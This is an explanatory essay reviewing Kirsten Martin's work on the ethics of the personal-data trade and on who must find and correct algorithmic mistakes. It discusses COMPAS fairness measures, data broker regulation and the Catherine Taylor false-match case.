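# Kirsten Martin's "Designing Ethical Algorithms" and her practical guidance for managers

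## Kirsten Martin and her 2015 article on the trade in personal data

Kirsten Martin is a business ethicist who studies what companies owe people when they collect their data or use computer systems to make decisions about them. She earned a bachelor's degree in industrial and operations engineering from the University of Michigan, then an MBA and a doctorate from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. At George Washington University she held a chair in business ethics and headed the department of strategic management and public policy. She then moved to the University of Notre Dame as a professor of technology ethics, and directed its Technology Ethics Center from 2021 to 2023. On 1 July 2025 she became dean of Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy (Carnegie Mellon University, *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz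 III Dean*). She is also interim faculty director of the university's Block Center for Technology and Society.

Martin writes for both scholars and managers. In law reviews and outlets such as the *Journal of Business Ethics*, she argues with other scholars, and several of these papers report surveys that she ran herself. In *MIS Quarterly Executive*, a journal for managers who run information systems, she gives practical advice. Dorothy Leidner, the journal's editor-in-chief, introduced the 2015 article in her *Editor's Comments* (Leidner, 2015). She wrote that a theory-oriented review pushes theory in a new direction, while a practice-oriented one identifies problems on the horizon and suggests how organisations might handle them. In both, she thought, the author's own insight matters more than the literature under review. Leidner classed Martin's article as practice-oriented, so it should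 be judged mainly as an argument. "Designing Ethical Algorithms", Martin's 2019 article on who must catch an algorithm's mistakes, appeared in the same journal.

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn data into an output, such as a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. The developer is the firm or team that designs the algorithm and decides how it can be used. The user is the organisation or employee that acts on the output, so a bank that buys a scoring program is a user and the loan applicant is not. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what a firm does, including people who have never bought from it. This last term matters most for the 2015 article, because many of the people the data describes have no dealings with the firms that hold it.

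### An industry with a supply chain

"Big data" usually means very large collections of information from many sources, and the methods for making predictions from them. In *Ethical Issues in the Big Data Industry*, Martin (2015) examined the trade in this data rather than the technology. A shop, website or app gathers information about its customers, and tracking companies follow the same people from site to site. Data brokers, also called aggregators, buy data from both, combine it and resell it. A company or public agency then uses the result to decide whom to target, and with what. Upstream in this chain means towards the source of the data, and downstream means towards its use.

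Treating big data as an industry rather than a technique extends the ethical question beyond whether one firm applied it decently. A buyer also has to answer for how its supplier obtained the data, and a seller for what its customers do with them. Martin's precedent is the food industry, where companies have come to answer for labour conditions and farming methods at suppliers they do not own. A data firm also chooses its suppliers and customers and gains from their practices, so she concludes that it shares responsibility for how people fare along the whole chain.

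Gain alone would be a weak reason for that conclusion, since a café may profit from the crowds at the casino next door without being to blame for anyone's losses. The firm's choices are a stronger reason, because it selected the supplier, could have asked questions, and pays to keep the practice going. On this reading, a firm's responsibility grows with what it can find out and change. A large buyer that can dictate terms has a good deal of responsibility, while a corner shop that installs a standard visitor-counting tool has rather little.

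Martin finds three problems upstream, among the suppliers of data. The data may be of poor quality. They may be biased, describing some people much better than others. For example, a city that locates potholes through an app on drivers' phones will learn least about the streets where few drivers have the app. The supplier may also have violated the expectations under which people shared their information. A buyer inherits all of these problems and may be unable to detect them, because a file of names and attributes looks the same however the seller obtained it.

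Martin also groups downstream harms, which depend on how the data is used, under three headings. A use can destroy value for the people it affects, for example by steering them to a worse deal. Martin's later essay, *Platforms, Privacy, and the Honeypot Problem* (2023), cited a working paper by Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti which found that behaviourally targeted advertisements included more expensive products from lower-quality sellers than untargeted alternatives did. A use can also diminish people's rights, as when an inference closes off an opportunity. Finally, a use can be disrespectful, by manipulating people or by treating something intimate as raw material for marketing.

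Martin's best-known example is the American retailer Target. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that a Target statistician had used purchases of about 25 products to score how likely a shopper was to be pregnant, so that the company could send her coupons at the right time. In the story that made the case famous, a father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving coupons for baby clothes, and later learned that she was pregnant. The case is useful to Martin because the problem it shows does not depend on error. A firm that had cleaned its data and corrected every bias would still have revealed the pregnancy to the girl's family. The case is much weaker as evidence of what prediction can do, because it is a single correct prediction and nobody has published how many women received the same coupons and were not pregnant.

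### Two problems that no single firm causes

Some harms become apparent only when the industry is considered as a whole. The first that Martin describes is surveillance, which she treats as a negative externality. Economists use this term for harm to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. Air pollution is a textbook example. One factory's emissions may do little damage, but the emissions of all factories together warm the planet, and no factory counts that damage in its accounts. Similarly, each company that captures, combines or uses personal data adds to the overall level of surveillance. Most of these companies are invisible to the people they watch, which increases the imbalance of knowledge between them.

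She calls the second problem "destructive demand". In a secondary market, firms resell what they first obtained in dealings with customers, and demand from that market can corrupt the original business. Joseph Jerome, then policy counsel at a Washington think tank, set out her three conditions in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Framing the "Big Data Industry"*. The customer-facing business becomes a front for the secondary market, standards and quality are lower in the secondary market than in the primary one, and the customer-facing firm has limited accountability to its customers for what it does in the secondary market. Where all three hold, a company will want to gather more data with less care, and its app or website becomes bait for collecting that data.

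Martin compares the trade in personal data to the mortgage business before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders sold home loans to banks, which pooled them and sold investors the right to the repayments. Once investors wanted more of these securities than careful lending could supply, a lender could profit from a loan that the borrower would never repay, because the lender would already have sold it. Martin warns that trouble is bound to follow in data too, once trading information matters more to a company than the service it offers.

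She returned to this idea in the 2023 essay, calling it a "honeypot". She compared it to a dealer who sells cars cheaply, makes the real money from repairs, lets the cars get worse so that they need repairing, and hides from buyers that the same company owns the repair shops. This version corrects a limitation in the 2015 one, which located the danger in selling data to others. By 2023 Martin was equally concerned with companies that don't sell the data but exploit it in another of their own businesses, such as an advertising exchange.

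### Four remedies

Martin addresses her advice to chief information officers and chief data officers. Her first remedy is to make the data supply chain visible. These officers must know, and be ready to disclose, where each data set came from and who buys the data their company sells. Martin expects disclosure to work partly through self-interest, because a company has a reason to care how its suppliers behave if the public can link it to them.

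The second is extra due process for firms that keep data on identifiable people. The officer would maintain audit trails, which record the data and steps that led to a given result. Interactive modelling would let a person change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, and the people concerned would have a way to object. Martin intends these procedures to cost money. If holding detailed files on individuals becomes more expensive, a company has a reason to hold fewer of them, and it starts to bear some of the cost of surveillance that it had been passing to everyone else.

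This is close to a pollution tax, with two differences that she does not resolve. A regulator can at least try to set a tax at the level of the damage, but the cost of an audit trail has no particular relation to the harm a file does. Much of that cost is also fixed, so it is the lightest burden for the largest holders of data, who contribute most to the surveillance.

Third, companies should disclose their sales of data, to address the missing accountability in destructive demand. An officer following this advice would tell customers that the company trades in their information as well as selling them a service. Fourth, companies should give a data integrity professional or a review board authority over the quality of the data coming in and the uses of the data going out. Martin surveyed 15 degree programmes in analytics to see where such people might come from, and she criticised business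 schools for rushing to train big-data specialists without requiring a course in ethics. The survey is fair evidence of what those schools taught around 2015, but it doesn't show whether a required course would change what graduates do once they have an employer and a sales target.

### How much the comparisons can bear

Nearly all of this argument rests on comparisons with other industries. Such comparisons can show that a pattern is possible, because it has occurred elsewhere, and can help an investigator decide which features to look for. They can also answer the objection that a demand is unprecedented. Food companies inspect their suppliers, for example, so it is possible for companies to do so. But comparisons cannot show that the same mechanism is at work in the data trade or how large the harm is, because those are questions of fact about data firms.

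The supply-chain comparison is the most convincing, because Martin uses it to argue about responsibility, and for that only the relations between firms need to be similar. But data are harder to trace than farm produce, because they can be copied freely and sometimes leave a firm without a sale. For example, hiQ Labs collected information from profiles on the networking site LinkedIn, worked out which people seemed to be looking for a new job, and could sell that knowledge to their employers. LinkedIn fought hiQ in court. It had not agreed to supply the data, so a map of contracts would have missed this link in the chain.

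The mortgage parallel is weaker at the point where Martin relies on it most. People who bought bad loans, many of them with borrowed money, lost what they had invested, and their losses brought the market down within a couple of years. A buyer of bad data wastes part of an advertising budget. The serious harm falls on the people in the files, who are not parties to the trade and cannot stop it by defaulting. So the comparison gives little reason to expect a crash. If anything, it suggests that a destructive market in data could continue indefinitely, which would be morally worse than a crash but less urgent for an executive.

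The seller's position also differs. A lender that had sold a loan was largely rid of the risk, whereas a website that sells data still has the customer, who may leave on finding out. This gives the site some reason to restrain itself, but only if customers do find out, so the disclosure remedy matters more than it first appears to.

Martin later gathered evidence on one of the factual questions, whether the damage spreads beyond the firm that causes it. *Privacy Governance for Institutional Trust* (Martin, 2019) reports a series of studies that asked people to judge typical secondary uses of data. They found most of the currently popular uses inappropriate, and such uses lowered their trust both in the company concerned and in the online market generally. Martin compared this to insider trading, which the law punishes to protect confidence in the whole market. The result supports the idea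 of a shared harm better than the pollution analogy alone did. But the studies measured what people think of practices a researcher describes to them, and don't show that people go online less or that firms lose by it.

Jerome welcomed the article, though he remarked that it dwelt mostly on the harms of big data. He valued its shift of attention from individual companies and alarming anecdotes to a system in which one could say who should act. He was less enthusiastic about the remedies. He observed that many of them amounted to more transparency and that they would not solve everything, but he urged industry and regulators to take them seriously. He also noticed how much Martin relied on a few influential organisations to set the standard, among them the Census Bureau and suppliers such as Palantir, Microsoft, SAP and IBM. That reliance looks optimistic, because such suppliers earn their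 money from customers who want to do more with data.

Jerome's approval carries slightly less weight because Martin sat on the Future of Privacy Forum's advisory board and, by his own account, the idea of review boards, which she recommended, first became popular at one of the forum's events.

### What data brokers must do now

Legislators have since turned parts of the list into law, and California has gone furthest. Its Delete Act covers data brokers, defined as businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. According to the state privacy regulator CalPrivacy's page *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, brokers must register every year, for a fee of $6,000 in 2026. They must also state whether they collect sensitive data such as citizenship or union membership, and whether they have shared data with foreign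 actors, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. These rules partly implement Martin's first and third remedies. The public learns which of these types of recipient a broker has shared data with but gets no list of named buyers, and none of the listed disclosures covers where the broker got the data.

Disclosure is also useful only if it is accurate. The regulator's enforcement staff have seen brokers file incorrect information, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned that an error brings a $200 fine for each day it stays in the registry, even if the broker did not mean to mislead. Such fines are small for a large business. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reported that one Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late.

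California's approach to due process relies on deletion. A resident can send a single request to more than 600 brokers, and since 1 August 2026 those brokers have had to collect the requests and delete matching records within 45 days, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains. More than 450,000 people had applied by about that month, according to the regulator's figures in Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Deletion removes people from a broker's files but does not let them see how the broker reached a conclusion about them or challenge that conclusion, which was the purpose of Martin's audit trails and interactive modelling.

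Independent audits begin in January 2028 and recur every three years. They will test whether brokers comply with the Act, a narrower task than the checks on quality and use that Martin wanted from a data integrity professional. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Seeks Feedback on Data Broker Audits* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator was still asking for advice on what records brokers should keep and who should qualify as an auditor. The campaign group EPIC (2026) replied that auditors should independently verify brokers' conclusions, because brokers had shown that they could not report on themselves accurately.

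The duties are lighter elsewhere in the United States. Early in 2026, four states had data broker laws and only California had a universal deletion tool, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*. A national standard was still a draft in June, when a House panel argued over a Republican bill that opponents called weak and too kind to companies, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. California's definition of a broker generally excludes shops and apps that sell data about their own customers. Those firms are at the centre of Martin's account of destructive demand, but the broker rules mostly apply to the companies that buy from them.

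## The 2019 argument about who must find, judge and correct an algorithm's mistakes

The 2015 article traced personal data along its supply chain to the company that uses it. *Designing Ethical Algorithms* (Martin, 2019) examined the next step, in which software turns that data into a decision about someone's job, loan or prison sentence. A decision is algorithmic if a computer procedure does some or all of the work, from advising a human to deciding alone. Martin thought nobody could build an algorithm that never errs, so she asked who has to deal with the errors.

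Martin starts from the claim that all decision-making produces mistakes, whether a person or a program decides. People can make mistakes innocently, by acting on bad information or reasoning badly in good faith. But someone chooses whether to provide a way of catching mistakes, and a lack of bad intent does not excuse failing to provide one. Much of that choice falls to the developer, who decides during design what users will be able to see and change. So a developer who prevents people from finding, judging and correcting mistakes takes on responsibility for those mistakes.

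Design can determine who is able to find, judge and correct mistakes, as in a factory. Before goods leave, workers normally look for flaws, judge whether each flaw is within the accepted range, and fix the bad items. An engineer could instead build a machine that labels every item and ships it immediately. The goods would be no worse than before, but nobody could stop a bad one from leaving.

Martin's test of an ethical algorithm is whether someone can identify, judge and correct its mistakes. An algorithm that errs fairly often can pass this test even when a more accurate one fails. A developer could also keep its program closed if it took on these tasks itself, but it couldn't sell a closed program and leave its customers to answer for the results.

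Martin classifies algorithms by their role in a decision, not their technique. A short formula that a company keeps secret may be harder to govern than a neural network whose users can test it. She thinks there is rarely a good reason for an algorithm to be inscrutable, and she distrusts companies that use complexity as an excuse, noting that the same excuse was once made for Enron and mortgage-backed securities.

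### Why the developer cannot plead neutrality

Martin's companion paper, *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017), had already rejected the defense a developer might offer, that an algorithm is a neutral tool and whoever uses it should answer for the use. She argued that algorithms carry values because they have moral consequences, reinforce or undercut ethical principles, and enable or diminish people's rights and dignity. They also influence which tasks people still do in a decision. A firm is therefore responsible both for the values in its algorithm and for how large a role it leaves to people.

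The claim about values is easiest to accept for algorithms that sort people by a score. Someone must choose the score that counts as a pass. A lower pass mark lets in more unsuitable people, while a higher one keeps out more suitable people, and no technical fact determines which is worse. But this doesn't show that the developer must choose, because the developer could let the user set the pass mark and so make the value judgement.

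Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019), in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, gave two reasons for still holding firms responsible: they largely control design, and no outside body yet examined how they designed and applied new digital technology. The first reason is as strong as before, but the second has weakened, at least in Europe, where the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the providers and deployers of AI systems.

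### Three kinds of mistake

Martin groups false positives and false negatives as category mistakes, which show up in an algorithm's result. A false positive wrongly puts someone in a category, such as predicting that a person will reoffend when they do not, while a false negative wrongly leaves someone out, such as rejecting a suitable job applicant. These mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Martin cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis systems did well on white men and much worse on black women.

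A process mistake is a flaw in how a decision is made, whatever the result. Each setting has norms about which facts are relevant. It would be improper to consider the criminal record of a defendant's father when estimating whether the defendant will reoffend, or a candidate's marital status when deciding on a promotion, even if either fact made the prediction more accurate. Algorithms that learn from past data can pick up such factors without anyone intending it. A firm that tests only for accuracy will miss them, and may even treat their use as an improvement.

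Which category mistake is worse depends on the setting. Doctors would generally rather suspect cancer in a healthy patient than overlook it in a sick one, so they try to avoid false negatives. Criminal courts try to avoid false positives, which would mean convicting innocent people. Employers' preferences change between stages of hiring. When choosing whom to interview, they can accept some doubtful candidates, and may get a more diverse pool by doing so, but when making the final offer they most want to avoid hiring the wrong person.

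Elementary decision theory, which Martin does not use, can be used to calculate how the cutoff should shift. Let P be the loss from passing an unsuitable applicant and R the loss from rejecting a suitable one. The employer does best to pass anyone whose chance of being suitable is above P / (P + R). If missing a suitable candidate is four times as bad as wasting an interview, it should interview everyone with more than a 20% chance. If a bad hire is four times as bad as a missed candidate, it should make offers only to applicants above 80%. The employer is likely to leave out the harm to the people it wrongly rejects, since R normally covers only the firm's own loss.

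### Comparison and second thoughts

Martin takes two remedies from research on how people make good decisions. The first is social embeddedness, her term for showing an output next to similar, past or alternative decisions, so that a user can see it might have been different. A judge might see a defendant's risk score next to those of others who committed the same crime or live in the same state. The software might also show how much the score depends on its assumptions, or let the judge try other inputs, as in the interactive modelling she recommended in 2015. These features help people find and judge mistakes.

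If earlier decisions were biased, a biased score will look normal when compared with them. Martin grants that the historical pattern is not necessarily better, but she values it as a way to measure progress. Users can measure progress this way only if they already have some idea of what counts as progress.

The second remedy is reflection, the ability to correct mistakes by questioning a past decision and changing how later ones are made. It matters most when an algorithm learns from its own results, because an uncorrected error becomes part of the data behind the next decision. False negatives are especially hard to correct, since an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Martin argues that they can be corrected, citing the writer Cathy O'Neil's observation that Amazon finds and corrects the false negatives in its marketing. The example makes correction look a little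 easier than it is in hiring, because a rejected applicant usually goes elsewhere, while a shopper who gets the wrong offer may well return.

She combines the two remedies in a figure with four cells:

| | Little reflection | Much reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Little social embeddedness** | A black box. Users cannot find, judge or correct mistakes, and the developer's responsibility is high. | Users can correct mistakes but cannot easily find or judge them. They see the algorithm as not useful. |
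| **Much social embeddedness** | Users can find and judge mistakes but cannot correct the process. They see the algorithm as not useful. | A fallible aid. Users can find, judge and correct mistakes, and the burden shifts to them. |

Martin assigns responsibility in only two of the cells. The other two describe a lot of ordinary office software, such as a program that shows a clerk an override button and a score with no explanation. By her own reasoning, the developer should stay responsible for whichever task the design blocks, but she does not say so explicitly. In the black-box cell she relieves the user of responsibility, which seems too lenient. A bank that chooses to buy a program it can't inspect is responsible for that choice, even if the developer is also responsible.

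### Who gets the blame when users have control

Developers could abuse the cell where the burden shifts to users by adding a few controls to the screen and then blaming the user for whatever goes wrong. Elish (2019) described how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

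One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information from a system others had designed, and that managers had let known faults continue.

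She finds a similar pattern in aviation. An autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot is left to blame.

Martin borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from Elish but uses it differently. She writes that autopilot designers create these zones on purpose, because some decisions are too important to leave to a computer, and she offers this as a precedent for giving people a larger role. Elish uses the term for a misattribution of blame. Martin's precedent therefore supports the opposite worry from the one she intends, because it shows a person given responsibility without control.

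Explanations can have the same effect as controls. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued that explanations produced after a decision can give people a false sense of control. Someone who learns that a bank refused them a loan for lack of collateral may be no better able to get one, yet can now seem partly responsible for the refusal. The designer also chooses what the explanation includes. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) likewise suggests that designs in which people and AI work together could shift blame towards users, while autonomous systems could draw attention to designers.

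Martin's argument still holds if her condition is taken strictly. She moves responsibility to users who are *able* to find, judge and correct mistakes, and a clerk who has an override button but only two minutes per case cannot do that. Users need information, authority, time and training, and a developer supplies only some of these. The employer has to supply the rest and should be held responsible when they are missing.

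### The threshold for important decisions

Martin suggests that the more important a decision is in society, the smaller an algorithm's proper role in it may be. She plots the algorithm's role against the decision's importance, which runs from minimal (where to place a cereal advertisement) to pivotal (imprisonment, health care, buying a house). The line on her graph slopes down, and an algorithm above it has too large a role.

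An algorithm can cross the line because its role in a decision grows, as Martin thinks happened when courts consulted the risk-scoring program COMPAS in sentencing, or because the decision becomes more important, as when Facebook's feed became a major source of news. A person can bring a decision back under the line, as a housing official did by questioning a false match against an applicant named Catherine Taylor.

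Martin gives no units for role or importance in her drawing and doesn't say who should settle disagreements, so two managers could accept the drawing completely and still disagree about every product they sell. Importance also combines several things that can vary independently, such as how severe a mistake is, whether anyone can reverse it and how many people it affects. For example, a million badly placed job advertisements may keep a whole group out of a trade, even though each one matters little.

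The slope of the threshold is also a problem, because an airbag makes a life-or-death decision with no human involved. Requiring the driver's approval would make nobody safer. Engineers govern airbags by testing them beforehand and recalling them afterwards. Martin could reply that the algorithm's role here is small because people can still govern it. But then "role" would no longer mean how much of the work the machine does, and the threshold would add little to her original test. The threshold is most useful as a reminder to devote more resources to oversight when more is at stake.

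### Three grounds for the developer's responsibility

Martin offers three grounds for putting these duties on developers. The first is their unique position, since nobody can find and correct mistakes later if developers do not provide for it. She compares them to doctors, who must give aid because they know how. The argument is persuasive about developers' access to the code, but much less so about their knowledge of how people will use it. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that designers cannot consider every situation in which a technology will be used, and that using it always carries responsibility. Developers' unique position therefore supports a duty to build in ways to find, judge and correct mistakes, but not holding them responsible for everything that follows.

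The second ground is membership. A firm that chooses to sell to courts, universities or employers joins their decision-making, and must learn and respect their norms. A firm that won't explain its product should not sell to courts, where due process is the norm. This ground contributes the most to the argument of the three, because it rests on a voluntary act and also defines the duty.

Martin's argument has a serious gap, because the norms of a setting may be unjust. If landlords in a city have long avoided certain tenants, a program that follows local practice will avoid them too. Martin clearly does not want this, since she lists a housing advertisement that excludes black, Asian and Hispanic people as a process mistake. The companion paper suggests a reply, because its appeals to rights, dignity and ethical principles can be used to criticise a community's habits. But she does not say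 whether these principles or local norms should take priority when they conflict, or how tenants who never agreed to the norms would get a say in them.

Her third ground is professional identity. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Martin and colleagues inferred that engineers who ignore such judgements still make them, but without much thought. Martin concludes that being a good developer includes designing for governance. This may well persuade a conscientious engineer, but it is the weakest of her three grounds for a duty. It partly redefines good work to include what she set out to prove, and an employee can rarely overrule a sales plan, so the case against firms has to rest on the other two grounds.

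### When the buyer adapts a general-purpose model

Both of those grounds are easiest to apply when a developer builds a program for one job and knows who will buy it. Today an employer can adapt a general-purpose model to rank CVs. The model's provider may never have heard of the employer, so it is hard to say that the provider took part in the hiring decision.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) why the law struggles here too. Legal liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. American product law can separate a faulty component from the product around it. But once a company has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own examples), nobody can cleanly separate the provider's contribution from the company's.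 They still argue against exempting providers, who keep control over the systems they release and have great market power.

The provider's choices also limit what the buyer can do. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) showed that when a provider trains a model to meet one standard of fairness, a company adapting it can undo that choice, but then does less well on its other aims. The buyer may not even know about the provider's choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks often stays with suppliers and never reaches the user who is supposed to manage them. Even a careful check by the buyer can go out of date, because the provider may later change the model, a problem that *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines.

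Martin's test can still help if people apply it to one mistake at a time, asking who could have found and corrected it. The provider would be responsible for changing the model without telling its customers, and the employer for using it to reject people without ever looking at whom it rejected.

### Her questions, and an example

Martin turns the argument into a list of questions for executives and development teams:

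- On identifying mistakes, she asks which types are possible, how often each occurs, how people will notice them in use, and whether the algorithm does better than the humans who decide now.
- On judging them, she asks which type the setting prefers, how much error it can tolerate, and whether mistakes fall unfairly on one group.
- On correcting them, she asks who should do it, how to fix a mistake before the decision takes effect, and how to stop it recurring.
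- On the algorithm's role, she asks whether the decision is pivotal, whether the level of automation suits it, and how much social embeddedness and reflection it needs.

Martin offers questions, not an audit procedure. She sets no sample size or pass mark, and a team could answer every question badly. One asks how responsible the executives *want* developers and users to be, which is odd in an article arguing that responsibility follows from what the design allows.

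An invented hiring example, which is not Martin's, shows how much work remains after someone asks the right question. An algorithm screens 1,000 applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Suitable, passed | 135 | 70 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 15 | 30 |
| Unsuitable, passed (false positives) | 45 | 30 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 405 | 270 |

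The algorithm is right about 880 people, an accuracy of 88%. It wrongly passes 10% of the unsuitable applicants in each group. But it rejects 10% of the suitable applicants in group A (15 of 150) and 30% in group B (30 of 100), so a suitable applicant from group B is three times as likely to lose the chance of a job.

The employer learns only about the people it let through. Of these, 75% in group A and 70% in group B are suitable, a difference it could easily put down to chance. To find the false negatives, it has to look at the people it turned away.

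Suppose it interviews a random 10% of them, 42 from group A and 30 from group B. On average it will find 1.5 suitable people in group A's sample and 3 in group B's. These numbers are far too small to settle the matter, because in about three such checks out of ten, group A's sample would contain at least as many suitable people as group B's. The interviewers will also make mistakes, and if they wrongly approve just 5% of unsuitable people, they will approve about two unsuitable people in group A's sample, more than the average number of suitable people in it.

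The employer could check more of the rejected applicants, or combine the checks from several rounds of hiring. Over ten rounds like this one, the employer would find about 15 and 30 suitable people on average, provided the applicants and the algorithm didn't change much.

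## What real cases show about the advice

Martin backs up her 2019 argument with stories, mostly taken from journalists and popular books, of algorithms that treated people badly. The original investigations and court records support much of what she says. But she describes one case inaccurately, and the best-known one is harder to interpret than she suggests.

### COMPAS and two meanings of unfairness

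COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Martin thinks it took on too large a role in sentencing. She says its results were biased against black defendants, who could not see what their scores were based on.

The evidence of bias comes from a 2016 investigation by an American news organisation, set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, then searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their analysis of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

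| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positives, as a share of people not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives, as a share of people arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests, as a share of people scoring 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

So among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as a risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the reporters had built their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rates of new arrest in the table are therefore too high, but the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

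The figures fit Martin's argument less closely than she implies. She writes about sentencing, but Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters also studied the scores and not how judges used them, so their findings can't establish that COMPAS had too large a role in anyone's case. Northpointe's secrecy is better evidence of that. ProPublica reported that the company had described the basics of its formula, which included education and whether a defendant had a job, but kept the specific calculations secret as proprietary, so a defendant could dispute a fact in the file but not how much it counted.

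Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of bias, arguing that the reporters had ignored the difference in reoffending rates between the two groups and that the company's scores were equally accurate for both. The last row of the table gives this reply some support, since a score of 5 or more meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe measured how many people with high scores reoffended, whereas ProPublica measured how many people who did not reoffend had high scores.

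Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an algorithm generally can't be fair in both senses when reoffending rates differ. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, V the share of high scorers who reoffend, and F the false negative rate. The algorithm correctly flags a fraction 1 − F of the reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − V) / V wrong ones, and all the wrong ones fall on people who do not reoffend, a fraction 1 − p of the group. So:

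false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − F)

Suppose V is 60% and F is 35% in both groups. With reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rates are 45% and 28%. This happens even if race isn't in the formula. A developer could equalize the false positive rates only by letting V or F differ between the groups, and Chouldechova found that a higher cutoff on the COMPAS scale left a large gap in the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score means the same risk in each group but reoffending rates differ, the average score for reoffenders and the average score for everyone else can't both be equal across the groups.

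Martin tells managers to ask whether mistakes fall disproportionately on one group and whether this is fair. For COMPAS, a manager could truthfully answer yes or no to the first question, depending on the measure. Martin says the outcomes were biased, adopting ProPublica's measure without defending it.

A better way to choose is to look at what happens to people with high scores, as Chouldechova does. If everyone above the cutoff spent 12 months longer in custody than everyone below it, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would spend about 2.6 months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants. If a high score instead brought help, such as a place on a training scheme, the false negatives, meaning reoffenders with low scores, would lose out. In Broward County, white reoffenders were more likely than black reoffenders to have low scores.

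Martin's remark that courts prefer to avoid false positives doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns convictions. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone. There is still a strong case for giving false positives the most weight where a score can lead to jail, since the people wrongly flagged may be locked up without having committed a new offence. But equalising false positive rates between black and white defendants would probably require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race. That looks like a process mistake by Martin's own definition. Managers who follow her instruction therefore need to say which error they are comparing, why it matters most in their setting, and what they will give up to reduce it.

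### When a person overrules the match

A local Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, for a job after the data company ChoicePoint reported that she had faced charges of intending to make and sell methamphetamine, according to Consumers Union's *Congress must address activities of the "fourth bureau"* (2011), a letter based on a *Washington Post* story. The charges were against another woman with the same name and birthday. Taylor found out only because the Red Cross sent her a copy of the file, according to Beyerstein's *Shadowy "Fourth Bureau" Mines Consumer Data*.

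Martin writes that a housing authority later rejected Taylor because of the same false information, until an official questioned it. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), the authority did not reject her. In April 2010 it ordered a background check from another company, Tenant Tracker. The report listed a Chantel Taylor, convicted of child abuse in Florida, and another Catherine Taylor, convicted of theft, forgery and drug possession in Illinois. Both had the applicant's date of birth. Wanda Taylor, a housing employee not related to the applicant, doubted the first match because of the name. She then read that the Illinois woman had a tattoo on her left ankle, looked at the applicant's ankle and saw none. She approved the family the same day.

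The true version supports Martin's view of the algorithm's role at least as well as her version does, because the employee caught the mistake before it did any damage. The employee was able to catch it because the report contained physical details and a warning to check them, and the applicant was in the room. An official with only a name and the word "match" could have had the same authority to overrule the computer but no grounds for doing so.

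Wanda Taylor could correct her own decision but not the records behind it. A records company had confused the applicant with the Illinois woman before, and the applicant had already sued two such companies. According to Consumers Union, she could not borrow in her own name or even volunteer with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Martin's fuller sense of correction includes stopping a mistake from recurring, which would have required the companies to change the records they held and passed on.

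Taylor's lawsuit against Tenant Tracker failed. The district court held that the report was technically accurate, because the people it listed had committed those crimes, and found no evidence of negligence. The court followed an earlier case in which a similar warning to users had protected a company. The 8th Circuit, in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), upheld the dismissal because brief frustration and unhappiness did not amount to actual damages. The employee's care thus helped the company as well as the applicant. Yet Tenant Tracker produced a clean report the next day, once it had more identifying details, which suggests it could have avoided the false match.

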